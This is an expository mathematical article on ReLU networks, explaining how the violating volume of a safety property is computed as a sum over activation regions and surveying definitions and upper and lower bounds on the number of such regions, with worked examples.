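# Number of linear regions of ReLU networks and the cost of summing their volumes

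## How a violating volume becomes a sum over regions

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network in which each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the function max(0, z) to the result. Because max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, the network computes a continuous function that divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine (linear plus a constant) on each one. Researchers have counted these regions since 2014, mostly to gauge how complicated a function a network of a given size can represent. We can also compute exactly what share of a network's possible inputs leads to a forbidden output by adding up volumes region by region, and the number of terms in that sum depends on the number of regions.

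The network has d inputs, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, with N hidden neurons in all. The input box B sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. A property is a requirement on the outputs, for example that a single output y never exceed 1/2. The violating volume is the volume of the set of inputs in B whose outputs break the property, and the violation rate is that volume divided by the volume of B.

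Most verification tools determine only whether the box contains any violating input. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) lists the limits of that answer. Two networks that each fail somewhere get the same result, so engineers can't use it to rank them or as a quantity to reduce during training. An engineer who has the violating set itself can also block unsafe actions at run time (shielding) or feed the violating inputs back into training. The paper's running example is a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a requirement that the output not fall below 0. On a grid with steps of 0.01, the output breaks the requirement at 8,951 of 10,201 points, a violation rate of 87.7%, but a yes-or-no verifier would return the same answer for a network that failed at only one of them.

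*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the same problem for agents trained by reinforcement learning: an agent that violates the property nearly everywhere looks the same as one that violates it only in rare cases. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximations of the violating set in a training loop for neural certificates, which are networks meant to prove that a controlled system stays safe.

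Drawing random inputs and counting the failures works very well for a violation rate near 87.7%, but not for rare failures. If one input in a million violates the property, ten thousand random draws will miss every violation about 99 times in 100. In *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020) measure sets of inputs symbolically for this reason, noting that statistical methods scale well but may understate the effect of improbable inputs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) likewise prefer bounds that hold with certainty to confidence intervals wherever the stakes are high. They address the more general problem of bounding the probability of an unsafe output under a given distribution of inputs. The violation rate is the case in which every input in the box is equally likely,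 so it equals the chance of an error in use only if real inputs are spread evenly over the box, which they seldom are.

### From an activation pattern to a polytope

Write h₀ = x. For each hidden layer j from 1 to L the network computes

zⱼ = Wⱼ hⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ  and then  hⱼ = max(0, zⱼ),

where Wⱼ is a matrix of weights, bⱼ is the vector of biases, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The entries of zⱼ are the pre-activations, the values that enter the ReLU. The output is y = V h + v, with h the vector that leaves the last hidden layer.

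A neuron is on at an input if its pre-activation there is positive, and off if it is zero or negative. The activation pattern of an input records which of the N hidden neurons are on. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share an activation pattern; here only the part inside the box matters.

Now fix a pattern a, without yet having any input in mind. The pre-activations of the first layer, W₁x + b₁, are affine in x whatever the pattern. A neuron that is on passes its pre-activation along unchanged, and a neuron that is off passes along 0. Both operations amount to multiplication by a diagonal matrix Dⱼ with a 1 for every neuron of layer j that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. So the first layer delivers D₁(W₁x + b₁), which is again affine, and the second layer applies another affine map to that. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, write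 the bookkeeping as a recursion. In the present notation it starts from C₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁ and continues with

Cⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ₊₁ Dⱼ Cⱼ  and  cⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ₊₁ Dⱼ cⱼ + bⱼ₊₁.

Under the pattern a, the pre-activations of layer j are Cⱼx + cⱼ. Applying the output layer gives the output as an affine function fₐ(x).

Each neuron now contributes one linear inequality in x. Its entry of Cⱼx + cⱼ must be positive if the pattern has the neuron on, and at most zero if the pattern has it off. These N inequalities and the box's 2d inequalities define the activation region inside the box, written Pₐ from here on. Since Pₐ is bounded and defined by finitely many linear inequalities, it is a convex polytope, possibly an empty one.

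The formula Cⱼx + cⱼ gives the true pre-activation only at inputs where the earlier layers follow the pattern. The inequalities defining Pₐ still pick out exactly the inputs with pattern a, because they impose the conditions of all layers at once. If an input meets the first-layer conditions, the second-layer formulas are correct for it. If it also meets the second-layer conditions, the third-layer formulas are correct, and so on. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) give this proof by induction in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*.

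They also work through a small case by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer's pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and −x₂. If the pattern is on, on, off in both layers, the first layer requires x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0 and outputs x₁, x₂ and 0. The second layer's pre-activations are then x₂ − x₁, x₂ and 0, which adds the condition x₂ > x₁. The region is therefore the wedge x₂ > x₁ > 0, where the network's output is −x₁. Six neurons allow 64 on/off patterns, but only seven occur anywhere in the plane, and the other 57 describe empty sets.

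*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes the boundaries between activation regions as bent hyperplanes. A first-layer neuron switches between on and off along a flat hyperplane. A deeper neuron's switching surface can bend, but only where it meets the switching surface of a neuron in an earlier layer. Within any one region of the earlier layers, it is flat, apart from degenerate choices of weights and biases. Every activation region is therefore convex. Linear regions, the maximal connected open sets on which the network computes one affine function, can combine several activation regions and need not be convex. Definitions of "linear region" vary, but the sum of volumes requires only activation regions.

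### Disjoint sets, shared boundaries and the sum

Each input in the box has exactly one pattern, so the regions Pₐ fill the box without gaps or overlap.

This argument relies on the convention that a pre-activation of exactly zero means "off". Software for linear programming and volume computation usually works with closed polytopes, so neighboring regions both include their shared boundary. The definition in *SyReNN* (2021), a tool that computes such decompositions, accordingly allows the pieces to overlap along their boundaries. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) shows that if two patterns differ at certain neurons, their closed regions meet where the pre-activations of all those neurons are zero. Ordinarily this overlap lies within a hyperplane, so it has no volume in d dimensions, just as a line segment has no area. Closing the regions then leaves the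 sum unchanged.

The word "ordinarily" is needed because a pre-activation can also be zero throughout a region of full dimension. This happens in the network that Stargalla and colleagues trace, where two second-layer neurons have the pre-activations max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), at least one of which is zero at every input. With closed inequalities, a program that lists patterns would find the wedge x₂ > x₁ > 0 twice, once with the second of these neurons off and once with it on, and would count its area twice. Hanin and Rolnick define regions by strict inequalities on both sides, and under that definition this network has no activation regions. The half-open convention counts each piece once. The problem is rare, because Hanin and Rolnick show that for any fixed weights, all but finitely many values of a neuron's bias rule it out. It is mainly a concern for networks without biases or with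 weights set by hand.

With the regions in place, the identity takes a few lines. Let U be the set of outputs that break the property. Then

violating volume = Σₐ vol(Pₐ ∩ {x : fₐ(x) ∈ U}),

where the sum runs over all activation patterns.

To prove it, let S be the set of violating inputs in the box. Since the regions Pₐ are disjoint and fill the box, S is the disjoint union of the sets S ∩ Pₐ. There are at most 2^N of these, and volume is additive over finitely many disjoint sets, so vol(S) is the sum of their volumes. On Pₐ the network computes fₐ, so S ∩ Pₐ consists of the points x in Pₐ for which fₐ(x) lies in U. If linear inequalities define U, then substituting fₐ(x) for y turns them into linear inequalities in x, and S ∩ Pₐ is a polytope.

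Sometimes the violating outputs do not form a single convex set. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that assigns a position to one of four parking lots by scoring each lot, with the requirement that at least 90% of the first lot's area be labelled correctly. A position in the first lot is mislabelled if any of the other three scores is higher than the first lot's score. More than one of these three conditions can hold at once, so adding up the volumes where each holds could count some positions more than once. The correct outputs do form a convex set, so the violating volume in each region can be found by subtracting the volume of the correct part from the volume of the whole region. This requires computing two volumes per region instead of one.

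The proof also works for any probability distribution over the inputs, because probability, like volume, adds up over disjoint sets. Chaudhari and Moura use this to write the distribution of a network's outputs as a sum over activation patterns, with one integral per region. In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) compute such a sum for trained classifiers. They split the input set into polytopes on which the predicted label is constant, integrate an estimated population density over each, and add up the results to see how many people's outcomes would change if only their race or sex were different.

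### An example on the unit square

Take two inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer with the two neurons

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and the output y = h₁ + h₂. The property is that y never exceeds 1/2. The first neuron switches along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and the second along the other diagonal, x₁ + x₂ = 1. Together they cut the square into four triangles of area 1/4 that meet at the centre.

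| h₁, h₂ | Region | y on the region | Violating part | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | left triangle | 0 | none | 0 |
| on, off | bottom triangle | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ > 1/2 | 1/16 |
| off, on | top triangle | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ > 3/2 | 1/16 |
| on, on | right triangle | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ > 3/4 | 3/16 |

In the bottom triangle, the violating part is a smaller triangle with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (3/4, 1/4). Its base is 1/2 and its height is 1/4, so its area is 1/16. The top triangle contains the mirror image. In the right triangle, the condition x₁ > 3/4 leaves a trapezoid of width 1/4 whose parallel sides have lengths 1/2 and 1, so its area is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The violating volume is 0 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 3/16 = 5/16. Since the square has area 1, this is also the violation rate, 31.25%.

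The same set can be described without regions. A sum of two ReLUs equals the largest of four affine functions: max(0, s) + max(0, t) = max(0, s, t, s + t). So y exceeds 1/2 exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 1/2, or x₁ + x₂ > 3/2, or x₁ > 3/4. In the square, the first two conditions each give a corner triangle of area 1/8, and the third gives a strip on the right of area 1/4. These areas add up to 1/2, which is too large because the strip overlaps each triangle in an area of 3/32. The triangles do not overlap each other, because x₁ − x₂ > 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ > 3/2 together would require x₁ > 1. Subtracting the two overlaps gives 1/2 − 6/32 = 5/16 again.

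The correction is easy here, but in general a union of m overlapping sets has up to 2^m − 1 intersections to account for, counting the sets themselves. The areas of single sets are added, those of pairwise intersections subtracted, those of triple intersections added again, and so on. With five hidden neurons in one layer and positive output weights, the description by maxima has a condition for every non-empty group of neurons, which makes 31 sets and more than two billion possible intersections. Most of these may well be empty, but a naive calculation has to check each one. The same network has at most 32 activation regions, and their volumes can be added without correction.

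### What the sum costs

If the box contains R regions and K pieces with violations, the calculation takes roughly R times the work of finding one region plus K times the work of measuring one violating piece. In the square, R is 4 and K is 3, so the calculation can be done by hand.

If the usual conjectures of complexity theory hold, no method can keep the total small for every network. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violating inputs on a grid is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Boetius and colleagues remark that such a result does not determine which instances can be solved in practice. That depends on how large the three quantities are for a particular network.

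The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so for large networks Zhang and colleagues approximate the set from inside and outside instead of computing it exactly. Testing one candidate pattern takes little computation by comparison. We can check in polynomial time whether the N + 2d conditions have a common solution by solving a linear program, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear inequalities. The difficulty in finding regions is avoiding tests of the enormous number of patterns whose regions are empty.

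Computing the volumes can be the slowest step, and Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues name it as the bottleneck of their method. Integrating a density directly over a polytope proved too slow beyond two dimensions, so they laid a grid over the inputs and measured the piece of each polytope in each grid cell. With eleven continuous inputs and ten steps per axis, that grid would have 10¹¹ cells. Uniformly distributed inputs make the grid unnecessary, but the volumes must still be computed. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) describes exact volumes as intractable in higher dimensions and examines a common substitute, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside a region. For a network trained on images of handwritten digits, that radius did not track the volume closely.

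## Choosing pieces that are convex and do not overlap

Each term of the sum needs a volume computation, so using fewer pieces would save work. Activation regions are one way to divide the box into pieces on which the network is affine, but coarser divisions exist. No two pieces may share any volume, and each piece should be convex because standard volume routines work on convex polytopes.

### Six definitions of a region

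Papers define "linear region" in different ways. Stargalla and colleagues collected six definitions from the literature and applied them to the six-neuron network from the previous section. The network outputs 0 where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, −x₁ where 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂, and −x₂ everywhere else.

| Kind of region | Definition | Always convex? | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (R₁) | all inputs with one activation pattern | yes | 7 |
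| Proper activation (R₂) | an activation region of full dimension | yes | 5 |
| Convex (R₃) | a full-dimensional cell in a division of the input space into convex cells that meet face to face, using as few such cells as possible | yes | 4 |
| Open connected (R₄) | a maximal connected open set on which the function is affine | no | 3 |
| Closed connected (R₅) | a maximal connected closed set of full dimension on which the function is affine | no | 3 |
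| Affine (R₆) | the set of all inputs where the function equals one particular affine function, if that set has full dimension | no | 3 |

Activation regions and proper activation regions depend on the network's neurons, whereas the other four kinds depend only on the function it computes, so two networks that compute the same function share them. The "linear regions" of the previous section are the open connected regions.

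Two of the seven activation regions in the example are the left and right halves of the x₁-axis, where the neurons with pre-activations x₂ and −x₂ are both off. These two regions have no area. Three of the other five have the output −x₂: the two lower quadrants and the wedge 0 < x₂ ≤ x₁. Merging them leaves three regions with nonzero area. The merged region has an angle of 225° at the origin, so it isn't convex. Making all pieces convex requires at least one cut, for instance down the negative x₂-axis, which brings the number of pieces to four.

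The counts always satisfy R₆ ≤ R₅ ≤ R₄ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₁, and each inequality can be strict. For example, the function max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin, so they count as two open connected regions but one closed connected region. If a function of one variable is zero on both sides of an isolated bump, the two sides don't touch, and they count as one region only under the affine definition.

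Two closed connected regions can overlap in more than their boundaries, and so can two affine regions. In the six-neuron network, the output is 0 on the right half of the x₁-axis, where the formulas 0 and −x₂ agree. The closed region for 0 therefore consists of a quadrant and a ray, and the ray runs through the interior of the region for −x₂. *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions* (Zanotti, 2025) gives an example where such a line segment joins two otherwise separate regions, so that four closed pieces are enough where five open ones are necessary. Two different affine functions agree at most on a hyperplane, so these overlaps have zero volume.

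Published counts may use different definitions of a region. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports exact numbers of "linear regions" in small networks trained on handwritten digits, but according to Stargalla and colleagues, the paper's program counts activation regions, which may include flat ones.

### What merging costs and saves

Merging starts from a list of convex pieces and their affine functions. Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks*, group the pieces by affine function, link two pieces in a group if they share a facet (a face of dimension d − 1), and join all pieces connected by these links. They prove that two full-dimensional polyhedra without overlapping interiors form one connected region exactly when they meet in dimension d − 1. Wang, in *Estimation and Comparison of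 Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, joins pieces that touch at all, which would also join the two opposite quadrants above. Stargalla and colleagues point out this error and propose the facet test instead. Each test takes some linear programming, and the number of pairs to test can grow with the square of the number of pieces.

The larger problem is that merging can produce a region that is not convex. For example, inside the box where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the merged region with output −x₂ has an area of 2.5, with 2 from the lower half and 1/2 from the wedge. A routine that takes a list of corners and measures their convex hull would return 3, because the hull fills in the dent at the origin.

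One could merge only where the result stays convex, but finding the best way to do so is hard because there are infinitely many places to put the cuts. Stargalla and colleagues know of no algorithm that is certain to finish. Zanotti gives an upper bound on the number of convex pieces needed. The graph of each of the R₆ affine functions is a hyperplane in d + 1 dimensions, and these hyperplanes cut one another into facets. By continuity, the network's graph contains either all or none of each facet, and the facets it contains project down to convex pieces. This gives at most R₆ · Σₖ C(R₆ − 1, k) pieces, with k running from 0 to d. For the three affine functions of the example, the bound is 12, three times the true minimum.

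Merging would usually save very little. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, two activation regions have different gradients if each has at least one neuron on in every layer. The gradient on a region is a sum over paths from input to output that pass only through neurons that are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. If two patterns differ at some neuron, a path through that neuron is open in one region and closed in the other. Equal gradients would then require the weights to satisfy a particular polynomial equation, which happens with probability zero when the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution.

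The theorem does not apply to the six-neuron network because its weights are all 0, 1 or −1. Real networks can also be in the exceptional set, for example after pruning, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

The theorem also excludes regions in which a whole layer is off. The output is then constant, and any number of such regions can merge. Wang's bounds indicate roughly how many there are in networks with two hidden layers and random, symmetrically distributed weights and biases. With four neurons per layer and at least four inputs, the expected number of linear regions is between about 73 and 88. The range is this wide because of the constant regions, since each of the 2⁴ = 16 first-layer patterns allows at most one region with the second layer entirely off. With twenty neurons per layer and at least twenty inputs, there are at most about a million such regions, out of an expected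 total of more than 870 million.

In deep and very narrow networks, by contrast, the output can be constant over the whole input space, so that all activation regions merge into one. Wang generated 5,000 random networks with seven inputs for each of several arrangements of ten neurons, and this happened often in arrangements such as five layers of two neurons. But constant regions are easy to handle without merging, because either the whole region violates the property or none of it does, and in the second case no volume needs to be computed.

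In a network with one hidden layer and one output, several neurons can switch along the same hyperplane and cancel each other's bends, as in max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, so the pieces on either side can be merged. Stargalla and colleagues show how to find all such hyperplanes in polynomial time. Once these are deleted, the remaining hyperplanes divide the space into exactly the open connected regions, which are all convex. In deeper networks, a switching surface can bend, so the regions are no longer guaranteed to be convex.

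Proper activation regions are the sensible default for the volume sum. They are convex and disjoint, the weights determine them directly, and a network with generic weights has hardly more of them than it has linear regions.

### "Or" conditions inside one region

Pieces from disjoint activation regions can still overlap if the violation is an "or" of several conditions, as in the parking-lot example. Suppose a classifier gives m classes the scores s₁, …, sₘ and picks the class with the highest score, and class 1 is correct throughout the box. The classifier is wrong wherever s₂ > s₁ or s₃ > s₁, and so on up to sₘ > s₁. All the scores are affine on an activation region Pₐ, so each of these conditions selects the part of Pₐ in a half-space, and the m − 1 parts can overlap.

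We can avoid this by cutting according to which wrong class scores highest. For each wrong class j, let

Vⱼ = {x in Pₐ : sⱼ(x) > s₁(x), and sⱼ(x) ≥ sₖ(x) for every other wrong class k}.

Every violating input has a highest-scoring wrong class, so the sets Vⱼ cover the violation. Each set is convex because it is defined by the linear inequalities of Pₐ and m − 1 more. Two of the sets meet only where their wrong classes tie. Lezeau and colleagues use this standard division to describe the regions of a maximum of affine functions as polyhedra. Each region of the network contributes at most m − 1 pieces, so K is at most (m − 1)R.

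Suppose there are three classes, and that one activation region fills the whole unit square, with scores

s₁ = 1,  s₂ = 2x₁,  s₃ = x₁ + x₂.

Class 2 scores higher than class 1 where x₁ > 1/2, and class 3 scores higher than class 1 where x₁ + x₂ > 1. Each region has area 1/2, but adding the areas counts their overlap twice. The sum of 1 would mean that every input in the square violates the property, yet (0, 0) satisfies it, with scores of 1, 0 and 0. Class 2 scores higher than class 3 where x₁ > x₂. So V₂, where class 2 scores highest, is the trapezoid with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), which has area 3/8. V₃, where class 3 scores highest, is the triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), which has area 1/4. The violating area is therefore 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8.

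Two wrong classes can have the same score throughout a region, for example where the output is constant. If classes 2 and 3 tie in this way, using "≥" in both directions makes V₂ and V₃ the same set. Requiring sⱼ > sₖ for every wrong class k < j assigns each tie to only one class.

Another way to divide the region works for any "or" of linear conditions, even if they don't come from a maximum. The conditions are put in some order, and piece i contains the inputs that meet condition i and fail all the earlier ones. The negation of a linear inequality is also a linear inequality, so the pieces are convex. In the example, the piece for class 2 is its full half of the square. The piece for class 3 is the rest of its own half, the triangle where x₁ ≤ 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ > 1. Their areas are 1/2 and 1/8, so the total is again 5/8.

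With ten classes, either cut gives up to nine pieces per region, while inclusion and exclusion would involve 511 sets. The subtraction method from the previous section (whole region minus correct part) needs only two volumes, however many classes there are. It seems better when the volumes are exact and there are many classes. It works poorly when violations are rare and the volumes are approximate. If a millionth of a region violates the property, a one percent error in either volume is far larger than the answer. The cuts make it possible to measure the violating pieces directly, and a linear program can discard the empty ones beforehand.

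### Regions counted twice or lost

Code can easily break the half-open convention, under which a pre-activation of zero means "off". Wang's program, for instance, splits a region at a neuron into a part where the pre-activation is at most zero and a part where it is at least zero, and keeps both unless one is empty. If the pre-activation is zero on the entire region, both parts are the entire region. The merging step later joins the two copies, so the count of linear regions is correct, but a sum of volumes over the unmerged list would include the region twice.

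In the six-neuron network, this would happen to all five proper activation regions. The total over the box from −1 to 1, which has area 4, would be 8.

It is just as easy to discard a full-dimensional polytope by mistake. To test whether a polytope has full dimension, Lezeau and colleagues solve a linear program that looks for a point satisfying every inequality strictly. A neuron stuck at zero contributes the inequality 0 ≤ 0, which can never hold strictly, so the test would wrongly find the polytope flat. They therefore delete these inequalities before the test. A program that skipped this step would discard all five regions and report an area of 0.

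Stargalla and colleagues describe a test that respects the convention. For each neuron that is on in the pattern, a linear program finds the largest value of its pre-activation over the closed polytope. If that value is zero for any of them, no input has the pattern. Of the two copies of a region, only the one with the stuck neuron off passes. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* instead records three states per neuron (negative, zero, positive) and assumes that the weights are not degenerate, so every full-dimensional region has a record without zeros. A simple check on any implementation is to add up the volumes of all regions, violating or not, and compare the total with the volume of the box. This detects doubled and missing regions unless their volumes cancel, but it requires measuring every region, so it best suits small test networks.

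Duplicate neurons are less dangerous because the flat pieces they create inflate the count and waste time but add nothing to the volume. If one neuron's weights and bias are a positive multiple of another's in the same layer, the two switch together, so no input turns one on and the other off. Under closed inequalities, that pattern can still describe a piece of the shared boundary. If the multiple is negative, one neuron turns on where the other turns off, and both are off on the boundary between. The two flat activation regions of the six-neuron network arise this way.

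The property can also cause overlap, because a requirement may apply to inputs in either of two boxes that overlap. For example, the boxes might be the square from 0 to 1 in both inputs and the square from 1/2 to 3/2 in both. Running the calculation on each and adding the results counts violations twice in their overlap, which has area 1/4. The same ordered cut as before avoids this by keeping the first square whole and splitting the rest of the second into the part with x₁ > 1, of area 1/2, and the part with x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ > 1, of area 1/4. In d dimensions, removing one box from another leaves at most 2d boxes, one for each face of the removed box. The denominator of the violation rate should then be the volume of the union, which is 1.75 here, not 2.

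## The largest number of regions an architecture allows

If the pieces are activation regions, the number of terms in the sum depends on how many regions meet the input box. The number of inputs d and the layer widths n₁ to n_L limit how many can. An upper bound holds for every choice of weights and biases, while a lower bound is proved by constructing particular weights that reach it. Stargalla and colleagues credit the first bounds in terms of architecture to Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio. The upper bounds below count regions in the whole input space, so they also hold for any box inside it.

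### One hidden layer

Each neuron of a single hidden layer switches along one hyperplane, so the activation regions are the cells of an arrangement of n hyperplanes in d dimensions. Write r(n, d) for the largest possible number of cells. Then

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n, and is zero if j exceeds n.

The proof adds the hyperplanes one at a time. Suppose n − 1 of them are in place and we add another, H. The old hyperplanes meet H in at most n − 1 flat sets of dimension d − 2, and these cut H into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) parts. Each part lies in a different old cell and splits that cell in two. Hence

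r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1),

and the formula follows by induction from C(n − 1, j) + C(n − 1, j − 1) = C(n, j). In the plane, the counts for zero to six lines are 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and 22. Hyperplanes in general position, where a small shift of any of them leaves the number of cells unchanged, reach the maximum. They can also reach it inside a box, because we can shrink the whole arrangement until every cell meets the box.

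Papers on neural networks usually credit the formula to Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 work on arrangements. *Using activation histograms to bound the number of affine regions* (Hinz, 2021) reports a conversation in which Zaslavsky instead traced it to Ludwig Schläfli, who wrote it down between 1850 and 1852.

When there are no more neurons than inputs, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ, so every activation pattern can occur. This was the case for the two neurons on the unit square in the first section, which gave 2² = 4 triangles. With many more neurons than inputs, the last term dominates and the count is close to n^d/d!. For 50 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 2,369,936 and n^d/d! gives about 2.6 million, while there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, patterns. So with few inputs, one wide layer produces only polynomially many regions, and nearly all patterns are empty.

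### How depth multiplies regions

A second-layer neuron switches on or off along a bent hyperplane that is flat inside each first-layer cell. The n₂ second-layer neurons therefore cut each cell along at most n₂ hyperplanes. These hyperplanes can differ from cell to cell, so the number of regions can multiply from layer to layer. Neurons added to the first layer only add more flat hyperplanes that cut through the whole space.

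The clearest case has one input and layers that fold the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself several times. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give a recipe for the weights. For three neurons it leads to

a = max(0, 10.5x − 1.5),  b = max(0, 7x − 3),  c = max(0, 5 − 7x),

and the combination g(x) = 5 − a + b − c. The neurons switch at 1/7, 3/7 and 5/7, which leaves four pieces:

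| Inputs | Neurons on | g(x) | Values of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/7 | c | 7x | rise from 0 to 1 |
| 1/7 to 3/7 | a, c | (3 − 7x)/2 | fall from 1 to 0 |
| 3/7 to 5/7 | a, b, c | (7x − 3)/2 | rise from 0 to 1 |
| 5/7 to 1 | a, b | (7 − 7x)/2 | fall from 1 to 0 |

The second layer uses the same three neurons, with g(x) in place of x. It can do this because g is an affine combination of the first layer's outputs. For instance, its first neuron has the pre-activation 10.5g − 1.5, which is 51 − 10.5a + 10.5b − 10.5c. This neuron switches wherever g(x) = 1/7. Since g runs once through the values between 0 and 1 on each of the four pieces, there are four such points, x = 1/49, 19/49, 23/49 and 47/49. The three neurons together add 12 switching points to the three from the first layer, and these 15 points cut the interval into 16 pieces. On each piece g(g(x)) again runs once between 0 and 1,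 so a third layer makes 64 pieces, and L layers make 4^L.

No other choice of weights does better. Within an interval where the earlier layers are affine, each neuron of layer l switches at most once, so the layer cuts the interval into at most n_l + 1 parts. For one input and layers of at least three neurons, the exact maximum is therefore

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ⋯ (n_L + 1).

Ten layers of three neurons allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 regions. Thirty neurons in one layer allow 31.

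The folding idea comes from Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues in 2014. In their version, every neuron switches on as x increases, so all neurons are off to the left of the first switching point and the layer's output is constant there. Later layers can't divide that piece, so they can divide only n of the n + 1 pieces, and the ten layers produce 3⁹ × 4 = 78,732 regions. Serra and colleagues reversed one neuron so that it switches off as x increases, which is why c above is on at the left end.

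### Lower bounds for several inputs

With d inputs, the construction divides the neurons among the inputs and folds each coordinate independently. For example, with two inputs and two layers of six neurons, three neurons in the first layer fold x₁ and three fold x₂. This cuts the unit square into 4 × 4 = 16 rectangles, and the layer maps each of them onto the entire square. The last layer doesn't need to fold, so its six neurons draw six lines in general position across the folded square, making 22 cells. Each rectangle contains a copy of all 22, so the network has 16 × 22 = 352 regions, while a single layer of twelve neurons has at most 79.

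In general, if every layer has at least 3d neurons, some choice of weights gives at least

(⌊n₁/d⌋ + 1)^d ⋯ (⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ + 1)^d · r(n_L, d)

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The 2014 bound is the same without the "+ 1", though it requires only d neurons per layer. For the two layers of six, it guarantees 3² × 22 = 198.

Arora, Basu and colleagues used a different construction in 2018. Their first layer makes many regions but outputs a single number, which the remaining layers fold. With 2m neurons in the first layer and w in each later one, the network has 2 · r(m − 1, d − 1) · w^(L−1) regions. The improved fold replaces w with w + 1 in this formula. Because the later layers fold only one dimension, the number of regions grows much more slowly with w than in the construction that folds every coordinate.

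### Upper bounds

N neurons have at most 2^N activation patterns, so the number of regions R is at most 2^N. Montúfar and colleagues gave this bound, which does not depend on the number of inputs, in 2014. In 2017 Raghu, Poole and colleagues showed that for a fixed number of inputs d and L layers of equal width n, the maximum number of regions grows no faster than n^(Ld), up to a constant factor.

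Montúfar sharpened this in the same year by applying the hyperplane formula to each layer in turn. The cuts that layer l makes in one cell can't have more independent directions than the network has inputs, or than any earlier layer has neurons. With d_l as the smallest of d, n₁, …, n_{l−1}, the bound is

R ≤ r(n₁, d₁) · r(n₂, d₂) ⋯ r(n_L, d_L).

Serra and colleagues noticed that neurons that are off also limit the number of regions. A neuron that is off on a cell outputs 0 there, so if only one neuron of a layer is on, the layer maps the entire cell into a line, and the next layer's hyperplanes make only parallel cuts in that cell. Later layers can't restore the lost dimensions.

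To turn this into a count, let M(l, k) bound the number of pieces that layers l to L can make from one cell, if the cell's image (the set of values that reach layer l from it) has dimension k. For the last layer, M(L, k) = r(n_L, k). For earlier layers,

M(l, k) = Σⱼ C(n_l, j) · M(l + 1, min(n_l − j, k)),

with j running from 0 to the smaller of n_l and k. Here j is the number of neurons in layer l that are off. A piece with j neurons off has n_l − j on, so its image has at most that dimension, and at most k. Layer l makes at most r(n_l, k) pieces, and only C(n_l, j) patterns have exactly j neurons off. The recurrence takes the most favourable case, in which the pieces have as few neurons off as these limits permit. The bound on R is M(1, d).

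For two inputs and two layers of three neurons, the three upper bounds are all different:

- 2^N gives 2⁶ = 64.
- Montúfar's product gives 7 × 7 = 49, because three lines make at most seven cells and each of those can be cut into seven.
- The recurrence gives 40. Of the seven first-layer cells, one has no neuron off, three have one off and three have two off. In the first four cells the image can have dimension 2, and the second layer can make seven pieces of each. In the other three only one neuron is on, so the three cuts are parallel and make at most four pieces. The total is 4 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 40.

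A single layer of six neurons can reach 22 regions. For the deeper network, 40 is only an upper bound, and the 2014 construction guarantees just seven regions at this size, so these figures don't prove that it can exceed 22. The six-neuron network of the previous sections has the deeper architecture and seven activation regions.

Hinz and van de Geer (2020), in *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, rewrote the recurrence as a product of matrices. After each layer, they count the regions whose image has dimension 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each layer multiplies this list of counts by a matrix. The bounds of 2014, 2017 and Serra and colleagues are all special cases. The matrix form also makes it easier to see how the bounds grow with depth. If n is odd and there are n inputs and n neurons in every layer, each additional layer multiplies the strongest of the three bounds by about 2^(n−1),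 half the layer's number of patterns. For layers of three neurons this factor is 4, which the one-input fold already achieves, so extra inputs hardly raise the growth rate of such narrow networks.

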